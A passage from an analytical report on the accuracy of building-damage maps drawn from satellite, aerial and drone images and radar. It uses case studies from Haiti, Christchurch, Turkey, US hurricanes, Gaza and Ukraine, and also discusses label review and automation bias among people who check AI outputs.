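An earlier, smaller test followed the Haiti earthquake of January 2010. GEO-CAN (Global Earth Observation – Catastrophe Assessment Network), a network of more than 600 volunteer experts, marked collapsed and badly damaged buildings in overhead images. *Port-au-Prince earthquake damage assessment using Pictometry* (Spence and Saito, 2010) reports that a British engineering group, the Earthquake Engineering Field Investigation Team (EEFIT), surveyed some of these buildings on the ground in April. EEFIT's comparison covered 142 buildings in Port-au-Prince, too few to represent the city.

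GEO-CAN and the engineers agreed on 93 of the 142 buildings, or 65 per cent, when damage was sorted into three groups (destroyed, very heavily damaged, and anything less). But GEO-CAN put 85 per cent of the buildings in the mildest group, while the engineers put 62 per cent there. Labels assigned at random in those proportions would match on 56 per cent of buildings.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Groß, Herfort and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring MapSwipe as a Crowdsourcing Tool for (Rapid) Damage Assessment*, give the formula as

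κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For Haiti, κ = (0.655 − 0.558) / (1 − 0.558), or 0.22. A common but arbitrary scale calls anything up to 0.2 "slight" and 0.21 to 0.4 "fair". For Typhoon Haiyan, the totals in the table above would give 34 per cent agreement by chance, so the actual 36 per cent amounts to a κ of only about 0.03.

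Like any measure of agreement, kappa does not show which party was wrong. In this basic form, it also counts confusing "destroyed" with "major damage" as just as serious as confusing "destroyed" with "undamaged". Groß and colleagues note that critics in remote sensing find kappa hard to interpret.

A second set of photographs of the same Haitian buildings, taken at a slant so that walls were visible as well as roofs, gave a κ of 0.31. The two sets differed mainly in the camera's angle. IMPACT Initiatives attributes the 0.22 to satellite images and the 0.31 to aerial images, but *Validating Assessments of Seismic Damage Made from Remote Sensing* (Booth, Saito and colleagues, 2011) describes the larger Haiti dataset, which gave the lower figure, as vertical aerial images with a resolution of 15 to 25 centimetres.

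The two kappas are not strictly comparable because the comparison with slanted images used five grades of damage instead of three, so simple counts are clearer. The engineers found 54 buildings that were very heavily damaged or destroyed. Readers of the vertical images had put 16 of these in one of the two worst grades, and readers of the slanted images had put 29.

Many of the missed buildings had suffered a soft-storey collapse, in which the ground floor gives way and the floors above come down largely intact. From directly above, the building has the same outline as before and is only lower. On one street with many such collapses, the engineers classed 23 of 41 buildings as destroyed, compared with 3 in the GEO-CAN assessment. Even the most careful study of a single vertical photograph would not reliably have closed that gap, but a view of the walls closed part of it.

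The engineers on the ground could not always see the whole building either. At one house with a locked gate, they could see only the front and recorded moderate damage. Both sets of aerial readers had recorded very heavy damage, possibly because of debris on the roof towards the back. A comparison that treats the ground survey as correct counts this as a mistake by the aerial readers, even though they may have been right.

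### Christchurch

After the February 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, about 200 GEO-CAN volunteers compared before-and-after images and outlined the buildings that looked damaged. Engineers working for the city council inspected 8,201 addresses and gave each a green, yellow or red safety tag. Foulser-Piggott, Spence and colleagues (2012) matched the two sets of records in *The use of remote sensing for post-earthquake damage assessment*.

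Of the locations that volunteers flagged as damaged, 94 per cent had a yellow or red tag, but so did 93 per cent of all surveyed addresses in the areas they had viewed. The paper concludes that false alarms were few, but flagging addresses at random would have done almost as well. The volunteers' grades of damage also showed no clear relation to the engineers' tags.

For a closer comparison, the researchers outlined every building in a central area 500 metres square. Volunteers had flagged 84 (47 per cent) of the 178 buildings that engineers had tagged yellow or red, and 9 of the 26 tagged green.

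The paper itself reports an omission error of 54 per cent, which includes the green-tagged buildings that volunteers did not flag. A later analysis, *Using Remote Sensing for Building Damage Assessment* (2016), puts omission at 64 per cent. IMPACT Initiatives cites an earlier draft with the same 64 per cent and an "overall accuracy" of 36 per cent. Since the two figures add to 100, the 36 per cent is probably the share of damaged buildings that volunteers found. If so, its match with the 36 per cent from the Philippines is a coincidence, because the Philippines figure is the share of all labels that were right.

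The Philippine report also cites Christchurch as evidence of the limits of satellite images, although only 16 of the volunteers used them and the rest worked from aerial photographs. Some of the damage the volunteers missed was inside buildings, where no overhead image could have shown it. Volunteers at every level of experience also missed some partly collapsed roofs, and they may well have misread the images in those cases. Some volunteers drew one outline around several damaged buildings, so some omissions were recording errors.

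GEO-CAN had no way to record that a building looked undamaged. If a building had no outline, a second reviewer could not tell whether a volunteer had judged it undamaged or nobody had looked at it. Foulser-Piggott and colleagues recommend that analysts mark undamaged buildings too.

Evidence from Christchurch also weakens Béland's defence of damage zones. *Using Remote Sensing for Building Damage Assessment* found that the image-based results did not reproduce the spatial pattern or the magnitude of the damage.

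### Professional analysts in Turkey

Data from Turkey later partly answered Béland's question about professionals. After the earthquakes of February 2023, analysts for the European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service graded building damage by eye from satellite images with a resolution finer than one metre. The Turkish environment ministry published damage grades for about 1.3 million buildings from its ground survey. *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sets of grades with each other and with several automated maps.

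The Copernicus labels matched the ministry's on whether a building had collapsed or was still standing 96.1 per cent of the time, but they missed 50.3 per cent of the buildings that the ministry had recorded as collapsed. Both figures are possible because so few buildings had collapsed. Since only 3.9 per cent of labels were wrong, collapsed buildings made up at most about 8 per cent of the comparison, and labelling every building "standing" would have scored at least 92 per cent.

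The study also shows that an AI's apparent error rate depends on the reference labels. One machine-learning method used radar images and had learned partly from Copernicus labels. It missed 3.7 per cent of collapsed buildings when judged against Copernicus labels and 23.0 per cent when judged against the ministry's. By the ministry's labels, it still missed fewer collapsed buildings than the Copernicus analysts did, but it raised so many false alarms that only 58.7 per cent of its labels matched the ministry's.

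The damage maps disagreed with one another as well. The highest correlations were 0.65 between Copernicus and the ministry and 0.62 between Copernicus and an AI map from Microsoft, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Most of the others were about 0.3 or lower. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the maps measured different things and one radar map had pixels 30 metres wide, wider than many houses. But the Microsoft map, made from images with a resolution of 30 to 50 centimetres, gave a damage score of 0 per cent to a building in Antakya that had damage to its sides and that EEFIT's engineers graded 4 out of 5.

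The two ground surveys, EEFIT's and the ministry's, agreed on whether a building had collapsed in only 76.5 per cent of cases. The version of the ministry's map used in the study dated from 20 February and may have been preliminary, while EEFIT visited in mid-March. The two also defined collapse differently. Errors or differences in the ministry's records may therefore explain some of the damage that Copernicus apparently missed, though it would take many of them to explain why it missed half of all collapsed buildings.

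### Do sharper images solve the problem?

The volunteers in the Philippines had images with a resolution of about one metre. IMPACT Initiatives predicted that better satellites and drones would eventually let volunteers judge even the smallest dwellings with confidence. Satellite images with a resolution of 30 centimetres are now common, and drones can record details a few centimetres across.

Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, compared labels from satellite images with labels from sharper drone images of the same 15,814 buildings after three American hurricanes, using the same damage scale for both. The labels disagreed for 29 to 36 per cent of buildings, depending on which satellite image they chose for each building. Satellite labels under-reported damage by at least 20.43 per cent relative to the drone labels.

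The differences were mostly in the middle of the scale. Among buildings with "major damage" in the drone images, satellite labels of "minor damage" or "no damage" were 2.38 times as common as labels of "major damage". Both sources gave about the same number of "destroyed" buildings.

A committee had reviewed these satellite labels, but without seeing the drone images. Labels from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4 per cent of the time. That agreement is some evidence that the satellite's view caused the larger gap, but the committee had looked at all the satellite images of a building together, which probably made the labels more alike.

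The study had no ground survey, so it cannot show that the drone labels were right. Manzini and colleagues write that after Hurricane Laura, agencies in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone images instead of inspections. People mislabelled the damage, and the agencies demolished houses that their owners could have repaired. Groß and colleagues found similarly weak agreement in Haiti after the 2021 earthquake. Volunteers' labels from drone images and Copernicus labels from satellite images had a κ of at most 0.16, and again there was no ground survey to check either set against.

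Sharper images make the Haiyan result a weaker guide to present-day maps. They show missing tiles and small holes that a one-metre pixel blurs away, so some evidence errors become reading errors that a second reviewer could catch. But the first reader also sees more in a sharper image, so the share of the remaining mistakes that a reviewer could catch might rise or fall. The Haiyan team went back to a sample of wrong labels and counted how many of the mistakes were visible in the image. Neither the Turkish study nor the hurricane study did this.

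Higher resolution doesn't reveal damage that the camera's angle hides. The vertical photographs of Haiti were sharper than the satellite images of Turkey taken 13 years later, but the people examining them still missed 38 of the 54 worst-damaged buildings.

### From disasters to war

Damage to walls and lower floors should be just as hard to see in a bombed town, because the camera is still overhead. A shell that enters through a wall may leave as little to see from above as a crushed ground floor, while a flattened block is easier to recognise. Counts of flattened buildings are therefore likely to be more reliable than counts of damaged ones, but they may still be too low, since some collapsed buildings were missing from the Copernicus maps.

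A gap between image labels and ground surveys is a bigger problem in a war than after a typhoon. In the Philippines, a gap of 10 to 13 days was already a concern, even though a typhoon passes only once. Shelling can hit the same street for months, so a label can be out of date before anyone reviews it.

The percentages do not apply to other towns, because they depend on the share of buildings destroyed. The Haiyan figures imply that volunteers gave the label "destroyed" to about 37 per cent of the buildings that were destroyed and 32 per cent of those that were not. In that survey, 14 per cent of buildings were destroyed, so 16 per cent of the "destroyed" labels were right. In a town where 60 per cent of buildings were destroyed, the same two rates would make more than 60 per cent of the labels right, even though the volunteers would be no better at telling which buildings were destroyed.

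## Checking war damage maps against other satellite data

Inspectors can seldom enter a war zone, so researchers check one satellite-based damage map against another. Gaza is the best-studied case. According to UNITAR's *From Space to Humanitarian Response*, OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, turned to the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) when collecting data on the ground there became impossible. Researchers who build automated damage maps also rely on UNOSAT's labels and usually treat them as correct.

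### How UNOSAT labels a building

UNOSAT's analysts compare satellite images from before and during the war by eye. Scher and Van Den Hoek (2025) set out the criteria in *Active InSAR monitoring of building damage in Gaza during the Israel-Hamas War*. A structure is "destroyed" if at least half of it appears to have collapsed, and "severely damaged" if the whole roof or some other visible part has. It is "moderately damaged" if the roof shows damage and large debris or sand deposits lie around the building. These grades describe what is visible from above and have no basis in structural engineering.

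The fourth class, "possibly damaged", covers small traces of debris next to a building and cases where the analyst is unsure. It also includes structures that UNOSAT labels automatically because they stand near a crater or a damaged building, so some of these labels are not based on visible damage to the building itself.

UNOSAT added the "possibly damaged" class in April 2024 and then applied it to its earlier surveys. UNOSAT (2024) originally counted 88,868 damaged structures in images taken on 29 February 2024. The revised data that Scher and Van Den Hoek used has about 123,900 for the same date, 39 per cent more. About 27,500 of these are "possibly damaged". The rest of the increase, about 7,500, is in the three older classes, so UNOSAT apparently revised some of its readings as well.

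The labels also affect estimates of lost housing. According to UN-Habitat, the July 2025 estimate of 282,904 damaged homes counted every home in a destroyed or severely damaged building, half of those in a moderately damaged building and a fifth of those in a "possibly damaged" one. A block of 50 flats with no visible damage could therefore add 10 homes to the total if a nearby crater led to it being labelled "possibly damaged".

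UNOSAT calls its October 2025 assessment preliminary and says it "has not yet been validated in the field" (UNOSAT, 2025).

### The latest figures for Gaza

The Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics put the number of damaged buildings in Gaza at about 201,290 as of 16 June 2026, or 82 per cent of the total (Altawell, 2026, *82% of Gaza buildings damaged in Israeli genocide, Palestinian statistics agency says*). Of the damaged buildings, 134,422 were destroyed and 13,848 severely damaged. OCHA's *Gaza Reported Impact Snapshot 2 September 2026* (2026) also gives 82 per cent, as does the UN agency for Palestine refugees, according to Global Issues' *Gaza* (2026).

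The three organisations giving the same figure do not appear to have reached it independently. OCHA credits UNOSAT for it, and Anadolu Agency's *İsrail soykırımında binaların yüzde 82'sinin zarar gördüğü Gazze'de Filistinliler barınma mücadelesi veriyor* reports that the statistics bureau also relied on UNOSAT's analyses.

The percentage also depends on how many buildings Gaza had before the war. The bureau's figures imply about 245,000. Volunteers mapping Gaza for OpenStreetMap outlined 330,079, and the same 201,290 damaged buildings would be 61 per cent of that total.

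Most of the recent change has been among structures already counted as damaged. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the total number of damaged or destroyed structures rose by about 8,500, while the number destroyed rose by about 32,400. Unless UNOSAT dropped many old labels, at least 23,000 of the structures newly labelled destroyed already had a milder damage label. Global Issues reports a 9 per cent rise in destroyed structures since the ceasefire of October 2025.

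### High scores mean agreement with analysts

Most of the automated methods below use Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite whose images are free and which works at night and through cloud. The simplest is the pixel-wise t-test, which Ballinger (2024) introduced in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*. For each 10-metre pixel, it compares the strength of the radar echo in about 30 images from before the war with its strength in about five later ones. The usual form of the statistic is

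t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x̄ is the average strength in each period, s its standard deviation and n the number of images. Dividing by the variation matters because the echo from a railway station changes all the time, whereas the echo from a house should be steady until something happens to the house. Rubble can return a stronger or a weaker echo than the building did, so Ballinger ignores the sign of t. He takes the largest value across two orbits and two polarisations of the radar signal, then averages over each building's outline.

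To test the method, Ballinger assembled 633,199 building outlines in 12 cities in Ukraine, Gaza, Syria and Iraq. Ballinger counted a building as damaged if a UNOSAT damage point fell on its outline, and undamaged otherwise. The method reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88 for eight Ukrainian cities together and 0.81 for Gaza. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen damaged building gets a higher score than a randomly chosen undamaged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

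The Ukrainian figure somewhat overstates how well the method finds damaged buildings within a city. Measured separately, the eight cities have AUCs from 0.72 to 0.88, so the combined figure is as good as the best single city. This is probably because the combined figure also counts how well the method ranks buildings in devastated Mariupol above buildings in Kharkiv, where under 1 per cent had damage labels, and that is easier than picking out the damaged house on a given street.

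The larger problem is that a building counts as damaged here only if UNOSAT labelled it damaged, so a method can lose points for finding damage that UNOSAT's analysts missed. Suppose a town has 1,000 damaged houses, and the analysts label the 700 whose damage shows from above. An automated map that marks the same 700 gets a perfect score. A better map that marks all 1,000 gets 300 false positives, and its precision, the share of its marks that count as correct, falls to 70 per cent.

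Something similar may have happened to the t-test. In Gaza, only 53 per cent of the building area it flagged had a UNOSAT label. Across all 12 cities, the median false positive was 31 metres from a building with a damage label, compared with 175 metres for buildings that the method correctly did not flag. Ballinger suggests that some of the false positives had damaged walls that the analysts could not see. He also points out that a 10-metre pixel can easily cover parts of both a ruin and the house next door, and that the radar images run for two months after UNOSAT's, long enough for new damage. Nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes without visiting the buildings.

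### Which buildings count as intact?

In *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine*, Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learning model on places that UNOSAT analysts had labelled destroyed or severely damaged. For examples of undamaged buildings, they used radar images of the same places from the year before the 2022 invasion. They object to counting every unlabelled building as intact, because the analysts may have missed damage or the damage may have happened after their image was taken.

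This is an improvement because no house with a ruined wall is labelled intact. But the undamaged examples all come from peacetime, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can tell a damaged house from an intact one beside it during the war. The examples of damage still come from UNOSAT. The team also had to assume that none of the damage predated the invasion, which it concedes may be untrue in Luhansk and Donetsk.

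On these stricter labels, the Zurich team reports an AUC of 81.3 per cent for its own model and 75.7 per cent for the t-test. The gap between the t-test's 0.76 here and Ballinger's 0.88 cannot be attributed simply to the stricter labels, because the two figures measure different things. Each Zurich figure is the average of two rates at a single cut-off, the shares of damaged and undamaged cases correctly identified, which were 84.6 and 78.0 per cent for the Zurich model. Ballinger's AUC covers all possible cut-offs, which usually gives a higher figure. The new test also scored pixels instead of whole buildings and dropped "moderately damaged" cases. Comparing the two methods within the Zurich study is fairer, since both were scored on the same test. The Zurich model did better, even though the t-test's cut-off had been tuned partly on cities in the test set.

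At the stricter cut-off that the team recommends, 90 per cent of the model's marks in the test were correct, but it found only 46.5 per cent of the damaged places. It also wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the undamaged cases. At that rate, the model would produce about 400,000 false alarms across Ukraine's 15 million larger buildings, and its estimate for the whole country was just over 400,000 damaged buildings.

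The two numbers are not directly comparable. The national estimate averages the pixels over each building and excludes buildings that the model had already flagged before the invasion, but it also gives each building eight chances to be flagged. The similarity between the numbers is still a reason for caution, and so is the team's own comparison with World Bank estimates of damage costs by area. The model's results agreed fairly well with those estimates near the front. Further away, the model found considerably more damage than the World Bank did, and the team suspects that it was misclassifying construction and other ordinary changes as war damage.

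Agreement with analysts in one city may also be weak evidence of agreement in another. Ballinger describes a 2021 study of Syria by Mueller and colleagues, who trained a neural network on UN damage labels and high-resolution optical images. Its AUC for Raqqa was 0.87 when trained on labels from that city, but 0.58 when trained only on Aleppo.

LMU's *Using public satellite imagery* (2026) describes a newer method, published by Racek and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus*, that uses no training labels and so cannot learn analysts' blind spots from them. It estimates the normal variation of each radar pixel and gives every later departure a p-value, the probability of a change at least that large from normal variation alone. The team applied it to the Beirut port explosion of 2020, Mariupol and Gaza. A small p-value shows only that the pixel changed in an unusual way, which could be because of a bomb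 or a new roof. Measuring how often the cause was a bomb still requires a list of buildings whose condition is known.

### How radar coherence works

Racek and colleagues, like Scher and Van Den Hoek, use a property of radar called coherence. Sentinel-1 sends out microwave pulses at an angle and records the strength and phase of each echo. The phase is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. The waves are 5.6 centimetres long, so moving a surface by even a centimetre changes the phase noticeably.

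Each pixel contains many reflecting surfaces, such as walls, balconies and kerbs, and their echoes add up to one combined value. That value looks random, but it is repeatable. If the surfaces stay where they are and the satellite returns to nearly the same point in space, the next pass will produce nearly the same pattern across neighbouring pixels. Coherence measures how well the pattern repeats:

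γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are complex numbers that give the strength and phase of one pixel on two dates, and the sums run over a small window of pixels. The asterisk reverses the sign of the second phase, so the phase of each product is the difference between the two dates. If that difference is about the same across the window, the products add up and γ is close to 1. If a building has collapsed and its surfaces now lie at random, the difference varies from pixel to pixel, so the products mostly cancel and γ drops towards 0.

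The radar beam comes in from the side, unlike an overhead camera's view. Part of it hits the wall facing the satellite, bounces down to the ground and returns. If a shell tears that wall open, or the ground floor gives way and the rest of the building drops by two metres, the beam's path changes even though the roof is whole. A Reuters report carried by Dawn says UNOSAT's counts may be too low because, for example, a building can collapse with its roof intact.

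Coherence therefore meets most of the definition of independent evidence. It comes from a different instrument, at a different angle, and it still works when there is cloud or the roof is intact. But growing crops, rain and building work all lower coherence, and the calculation needs a window of pixels, which reduces detail. Scher and Van Den Hoek's map uses a 40-metre grid, so each cell covers 1,600 square metres, ten times the area of the average building in Gaza. A drop in coherence is good evidence of change in a cluster of houses but much weaker evidence about any one of them.

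### What 92.5 per cent means

Scher and Van Den Hoek mapped damage in Gaza roughly every week for the first year of the war. They paired each wartime radar image with up to 25 images from before the war and averaged the coherence of the pairs. They did the same for an image taken about a year earlier, so that both averages came from the same season. They counted a cell as damaged if its coherence had fallen by more than a fixed amount and was more than two standard deviations below its pre-war average. If a cell's pre-war coherence averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, a fall to 0.45 would be about 3.1 standard deviations.

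This cannot work where coherence was low or unstable to begin with, as it is among orchards and greenhouses. The researchers therefore defined areas valid for monitoring, which left out 14.4 per cent of buildings. They report results with and without the excluded areas.

| | Valid areas | All areas |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall agreement with UNOSAT | 92.5% | 86.9% |
| UNOSAT damage locations detected | 86.2% | 74.8% |
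| False positives on pre-war dates | 1.2% | 1.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method detected 92.5 per cent of UNOSAT's damage labels. But the results section gives 86.2 per cent for detection and 92.5 per cent for overall agreement. The researchers tested each location twice, once during the war, when the right answer was "damaged", and once before it, when the right answer was "undamaged". Overall agreement is the average of the two success rates, 86.2 and 98.8 per cent, so a method that never flagged anything would score 50 per cent.

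The detection rate also varied over time. For the first UNOSAT survey, from 15 October 2023, the radar method found 56 per cent of the damage locations in valid areas and 45 per cent overall. By September 2024 the figures were 92 and 79 per cent. The totals give more weight to later surveys because a building damaged in the first week is counted again in every survey that follows, so fewer than 164,000 locations produced 928,397 labels. An aid worker using the map in the second week of the war would have had much less complete information than the average suggests.

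About a quarter of those labels were "possibly damaged". When UNOSAT gave a building that label only because a neighbouring building was damaged, a radar "miss" may have been correct, and a radar "hit" may have come from the neighbour's damage, since the two buildings often share a cell.

The radar supports the analysts' general picture well, because two instruments with different weaknesses would be unlikely to show the same ruined districts by accident. It gives less support to any single label, because in a district where most buildings are in ruins, coherence falls for intact houses too. The method also records only whether damage has occurred, not further strikes on the same spot, so it would miss most of the recent change in Gaza, where structures have gone from damaged to destroyed.

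Scher and Van Den Hoek also merged their map with UNOSAT's, counting a building if either source marked it. That gave more than 214,000 buildings by the end of the study in October 2024, 31 per cent more than UNOSAT's total from early September. Some of the additional buildings may have been damaged between those dates, and some are probably damaged buildings with intact roofs. Others are probably undamaged buildings in damaged cells, and a merged map keeps the false alarms of both sources. UNOSAT does not publish the building outlines it works from, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference arises because the two teams divided the same structures differently.

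### Testing a method on dates before the war

The figure of 1.2 per cent is better supported than the others. Scher and Van Den Hoek ran their method on radar images from before October 2023 as though a war had been under way. Since there was no war damage to find, any damage the method detected was a false alarm. They could therefore identify false alarms without visiting Gaza or relying on anyone's labels.

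Some of the false alarms had simple explanations. In one neighbourhood, the method classified building work as damage. Buildings with open roofs in 2021 had finished roofs by 2022, and many later gained solar panels.

Coherence methods have long been criticised for false alarms. Ballinger quotes a NASA handbook's warning that they tend to have very large false positive rates, and chose to use echo strength partly for that reason. The false positive rate of 1.2 per cent here suggests that averaging many pairs and matching the seasons can suppress most of the false alarms that arise in peacetime.

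In wartime, new tents, bulldozed rubble and abandoned fields can lower coherence even where no building has been damaged. The researchers checked a stretch of desert in southern Israel and found that coherence there barely changed during the war. This helps rule out weather or a satellite fault, but it can't rule out the effects of tents or rubble, because the desert had neither.

The pre-war test also leaves out what may be the most common kind of false alarm. In Ballinger's data, false positives clustered around buildings that were actually damaged. These mistakes can't appear in the pre-war test, because in a year without bombing no intact house shares a cell with a bombed one.

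Two details of the test probably also affect the figure. It covered only the places that UNOSAT later labelled as damaged, which may differ from the buildings that survived. It also used nine radar images, one for each UNOSAT survey, whereas the weekly map uses 61. More images mean more chances for a false alarm, and the rate in valid areas rose from 0.3 per cent at the first survey date to 1.75 per cent at the last. The finished map compensates by counting a building only after a second detection. Even so, it is safest to read 1.2 per cent as the false alarm rate for ordinary peacetime changes, and to expect a higher rate in a war.

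### Why there is no such test for missed damage

Researchers can count false alarms using satellite data from before the war, when buildings were certainly intact. Counting misses is harder because no date guarantees that a building is damaged. Someone has to find damaged buildings first, and they will tend to find the ones that are easy to see.

UNOSAT's list has this problem. The 86.2 per cent is the share of damage noticed from above that the radar also registered. It does not measure how well the radar detects damage to buildings with crushed ground floors and sound roofs, where a second source would be most useful. If the analysts and the radar both miss a damaged building, comparing their maps will not reveal it.

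A partial substitute would be a set of buildings that other evidence, such as street photographs, shows to be damaged. Dietrich and colleagues mention a study of Mariupol by Huang and colleagues that used labels from social media images and reached about 60 per cent accuracy across four classes. But people photograph spectacular ruins more often than cracked columns, so a catch rate measured on such pictures is likely to be too high.

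Scher and Van Den Hoek cite one figure for what UNOSAT-style mapping misses, an omission rate of 26.8 per cent. It comes from a 2011 article by Rathje and colleagues about damage in Port-au-Prince from the 2010 Haiti earthquake, not war damage. The citation also needs care, because Scher and Van Den Hoek elsewhere list the same article among studies that used UNOSAT's data as ground truth, which is an odd description of a study that tested those data.

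The omission rate of 26.8 per cent cannot be applied directly to Gaza, where UNOSAT now labels 82 per cent of structures as damaged. If those labels are right, the analysts have missed at most 18 per cent of the damage, even if all the remaining structures are damaged. A rate of 26.8 per cent would be possible only if many of the existing labels were wrong.

### Ground surveys in war zones

Only inspections can settle these questions, and they have not yet done so for the maps discussed here. Scher and Van Den Hoek state that neither their data nor UNOSAT's have been validated in the field. Ballinger's results for Mosul, Raqqa, Aleppo and Ukraine all rely on UNOSAT's labels, and Dietrich and colleagues knew of no other public map of Ukraine with damage labels for individual buildings. The World Bank's *Damage to Buildings and Infrastructure* warns that its radar-based maps of Gaza have not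 been checked against field surveys or satellite imagery. Its team planned to buy high-resolution images to verify them, but that would again compare radar with images taken from above.

Engineers have sometimes surveyed damage in Gaza building by building. After the 2014 war, UNOSAT (2014) reported that its maps had helped plan one such survey. Comparing the survey's findings with UNOSAT's earlier labels would have given an error rate for its wartime work, but the report came out before the survey was finished.

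A new field survey of Gaza's housing could provide another chance to check UNOSAT's damage labels. The Arab and International Organization to Construct in Palestine (AIOCP) began the survey in January 2026, with 60 field teams and 120 engineers, and describes it in *Integrated National Damage Assessment System* (2026). They grade each building and home as having minor, moderate or severe damage, or as destroyed. The preliminary results, up to the end of March, do not include a comparison with UNOSAT's labels.

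Such a comparison would take some care. The engineers call damage severe when it affects columns, beams or load-bearing walls, whereas UNOSAT's analysts look for a fallen roof, so the two could disagree about a building without either being wrong. The dates would have to match, because buildings have continued to come down since the ceasefire. Engineers can also survey only the places they can reach. The survey's statistics for Rafah come from aerial imagery, so a comparison there would again be between two sets of images.

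## One reviewer, a committee or a crowd

When nobody can inspect a building or get a second kind of evidence about it, an organisation can still ask more people to look at the same image. These reviewers can check one another's work in turn, discuss the image as a committee, or vote without seeing one another's answers. None of these arrangements corrects evidence errors, but they differ in how many reading errors they catch and how many correct labels they make wrong.

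### What a committee changed after one reviewer

Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, analyse 74,128 damage labels for buildings seen from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites after nine American disasters, mostly hurricanes. Of the 187 people who made the first labels, 179 were school pupils who volunteered through educational events. They had seven minutes of instruction and about 45 minutes of feedback while they worked, and typically spent two seconds or less on each building outline. A single reviewer then approved, edited or rejected each image tile. Finally, a committee checked all the labels and corrected those it thought wrong.

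The study reports revision rates, the share of labels that a later review stage changes. These rates measure disagreement between stages, not error.

| | Drone | Crewed aircraft | Satellite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approximate pixel size | 3 cm | 15 cm | 30 cm |
| Labels | 20,041 | 20,695 | 33,392 |
| First labels that differ from the committee's | unknown | 25.27% | 36.95% |
| Labels after individual review that differ from the committee's | 6.85% | 14.05% | 20.86% |

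The first drone labels are missing because the labelling software did not keep them.

The other published percentages imply that the reviewer changed about 240 of every 1,000 satellite labels. The committee kept 185 of those changes, restored the original label in 25 cases and chose a third label in 30. It also changed 154 of the 760 or so labels that the reviewer had left alone. The committee usually agreed with reviewers' changes. About three quarters of its own changes to the reviewed satellite labels were to ones the reviewer had not changed, and for crewed aircraft the share was about four fifths.

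The committee's verdict cannot be treated as ground truth, because its members judged from the same images and nobody visited the buildings. They also worked from a map that already carried labels, so they too may have left some mistakes uncorrected. When individual reviewers raised or lowered a damage grade on satellite images, they lowered it 74.3 per cent of the time, whereas the committee raised it 63.2 per cent of the time. Both could have been right if they were correcting different buildings. But in the earlier hurricane comparison, committee-approved satellite labels still recorded less damage than drone labels did, so some of the reviewers' reductions may have been mistakes.

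The comparison between reviewers and the committee was also uneven, because reviewers saw tiles that often cut a building in two, while the committee saw whole buildings. Software had joined the pieces and kept the highest damage grade among them, so some of the committee's changes probably lowered grades that this rule had set too high. The rule cannot explain most of the changes, because it could only raise grades and the committee mostly raised them further.

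Manzini, Perali and colleagues recommend committee discussion over individual review alone. Their data fit that advice, but they did not test a second individual reviewer in place of the committee. A second review, a view of the whole building and the discussion itself could each explain part of the difference.

The percentages do not apply to AI damage maps, because these were human labels, many of them made in a hurry by teenagers, and an AI system would make different mistakes. But people reviewing AI maps may well share these reviewers' habit of leaving wrong-looking labels alone, since experiments with AI outputs have found something similar.

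### Why people approve an AI's mistakes

One reason reviewers approve wrong answers is that approving an answer usually takes a click, while correcting it takes longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

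Automation bias can lead a person to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission) or to accept something wrong that the machine proposed (an error of commission).

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that provides figures on errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads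 them.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, got a milder result with a commercial system. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without the AI's marks, at least four weeks apart. When the AI marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers confidently dismissed the spot in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without the marks. Very experienced readers dismissed it in 19 of 30 readings with or without the mark. The AI also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69 per cent of the aneurysms alone and all of them with its marks.

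Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding they doubted, for fear of legal consequences. Such a reviewer may have read the image correctly and still not overrule the AI, and more training in reading scans would not change that. The study's correct answers were reference labels that two senior neuroradiologists had agreed on from the scans, and a more definitive test was available for only one patient.

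Better reference data were available to Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, who checked mammogram readings against tissue samples or two years of follow-up. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw marks that either an AI or another radiologist had made. According to the table of outcomes, they corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings, a catch rate of 48 per cent, and spoiled 68 of 1,314 right ones, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Accuracy rose from 75 to 83 per cent. (The accuracy figures that the paper gives separately for the first readers imply fewer wrong first readings than this table, so the rates are approximate.)

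The second readers dismissed 49 per cent of the false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers (38 per cent) that the first reader had missed. Omissions are also harder for a map reviewer to catch, because a red dot shows which house to recheck, while a missed ruin is unmarked like the intact houses.

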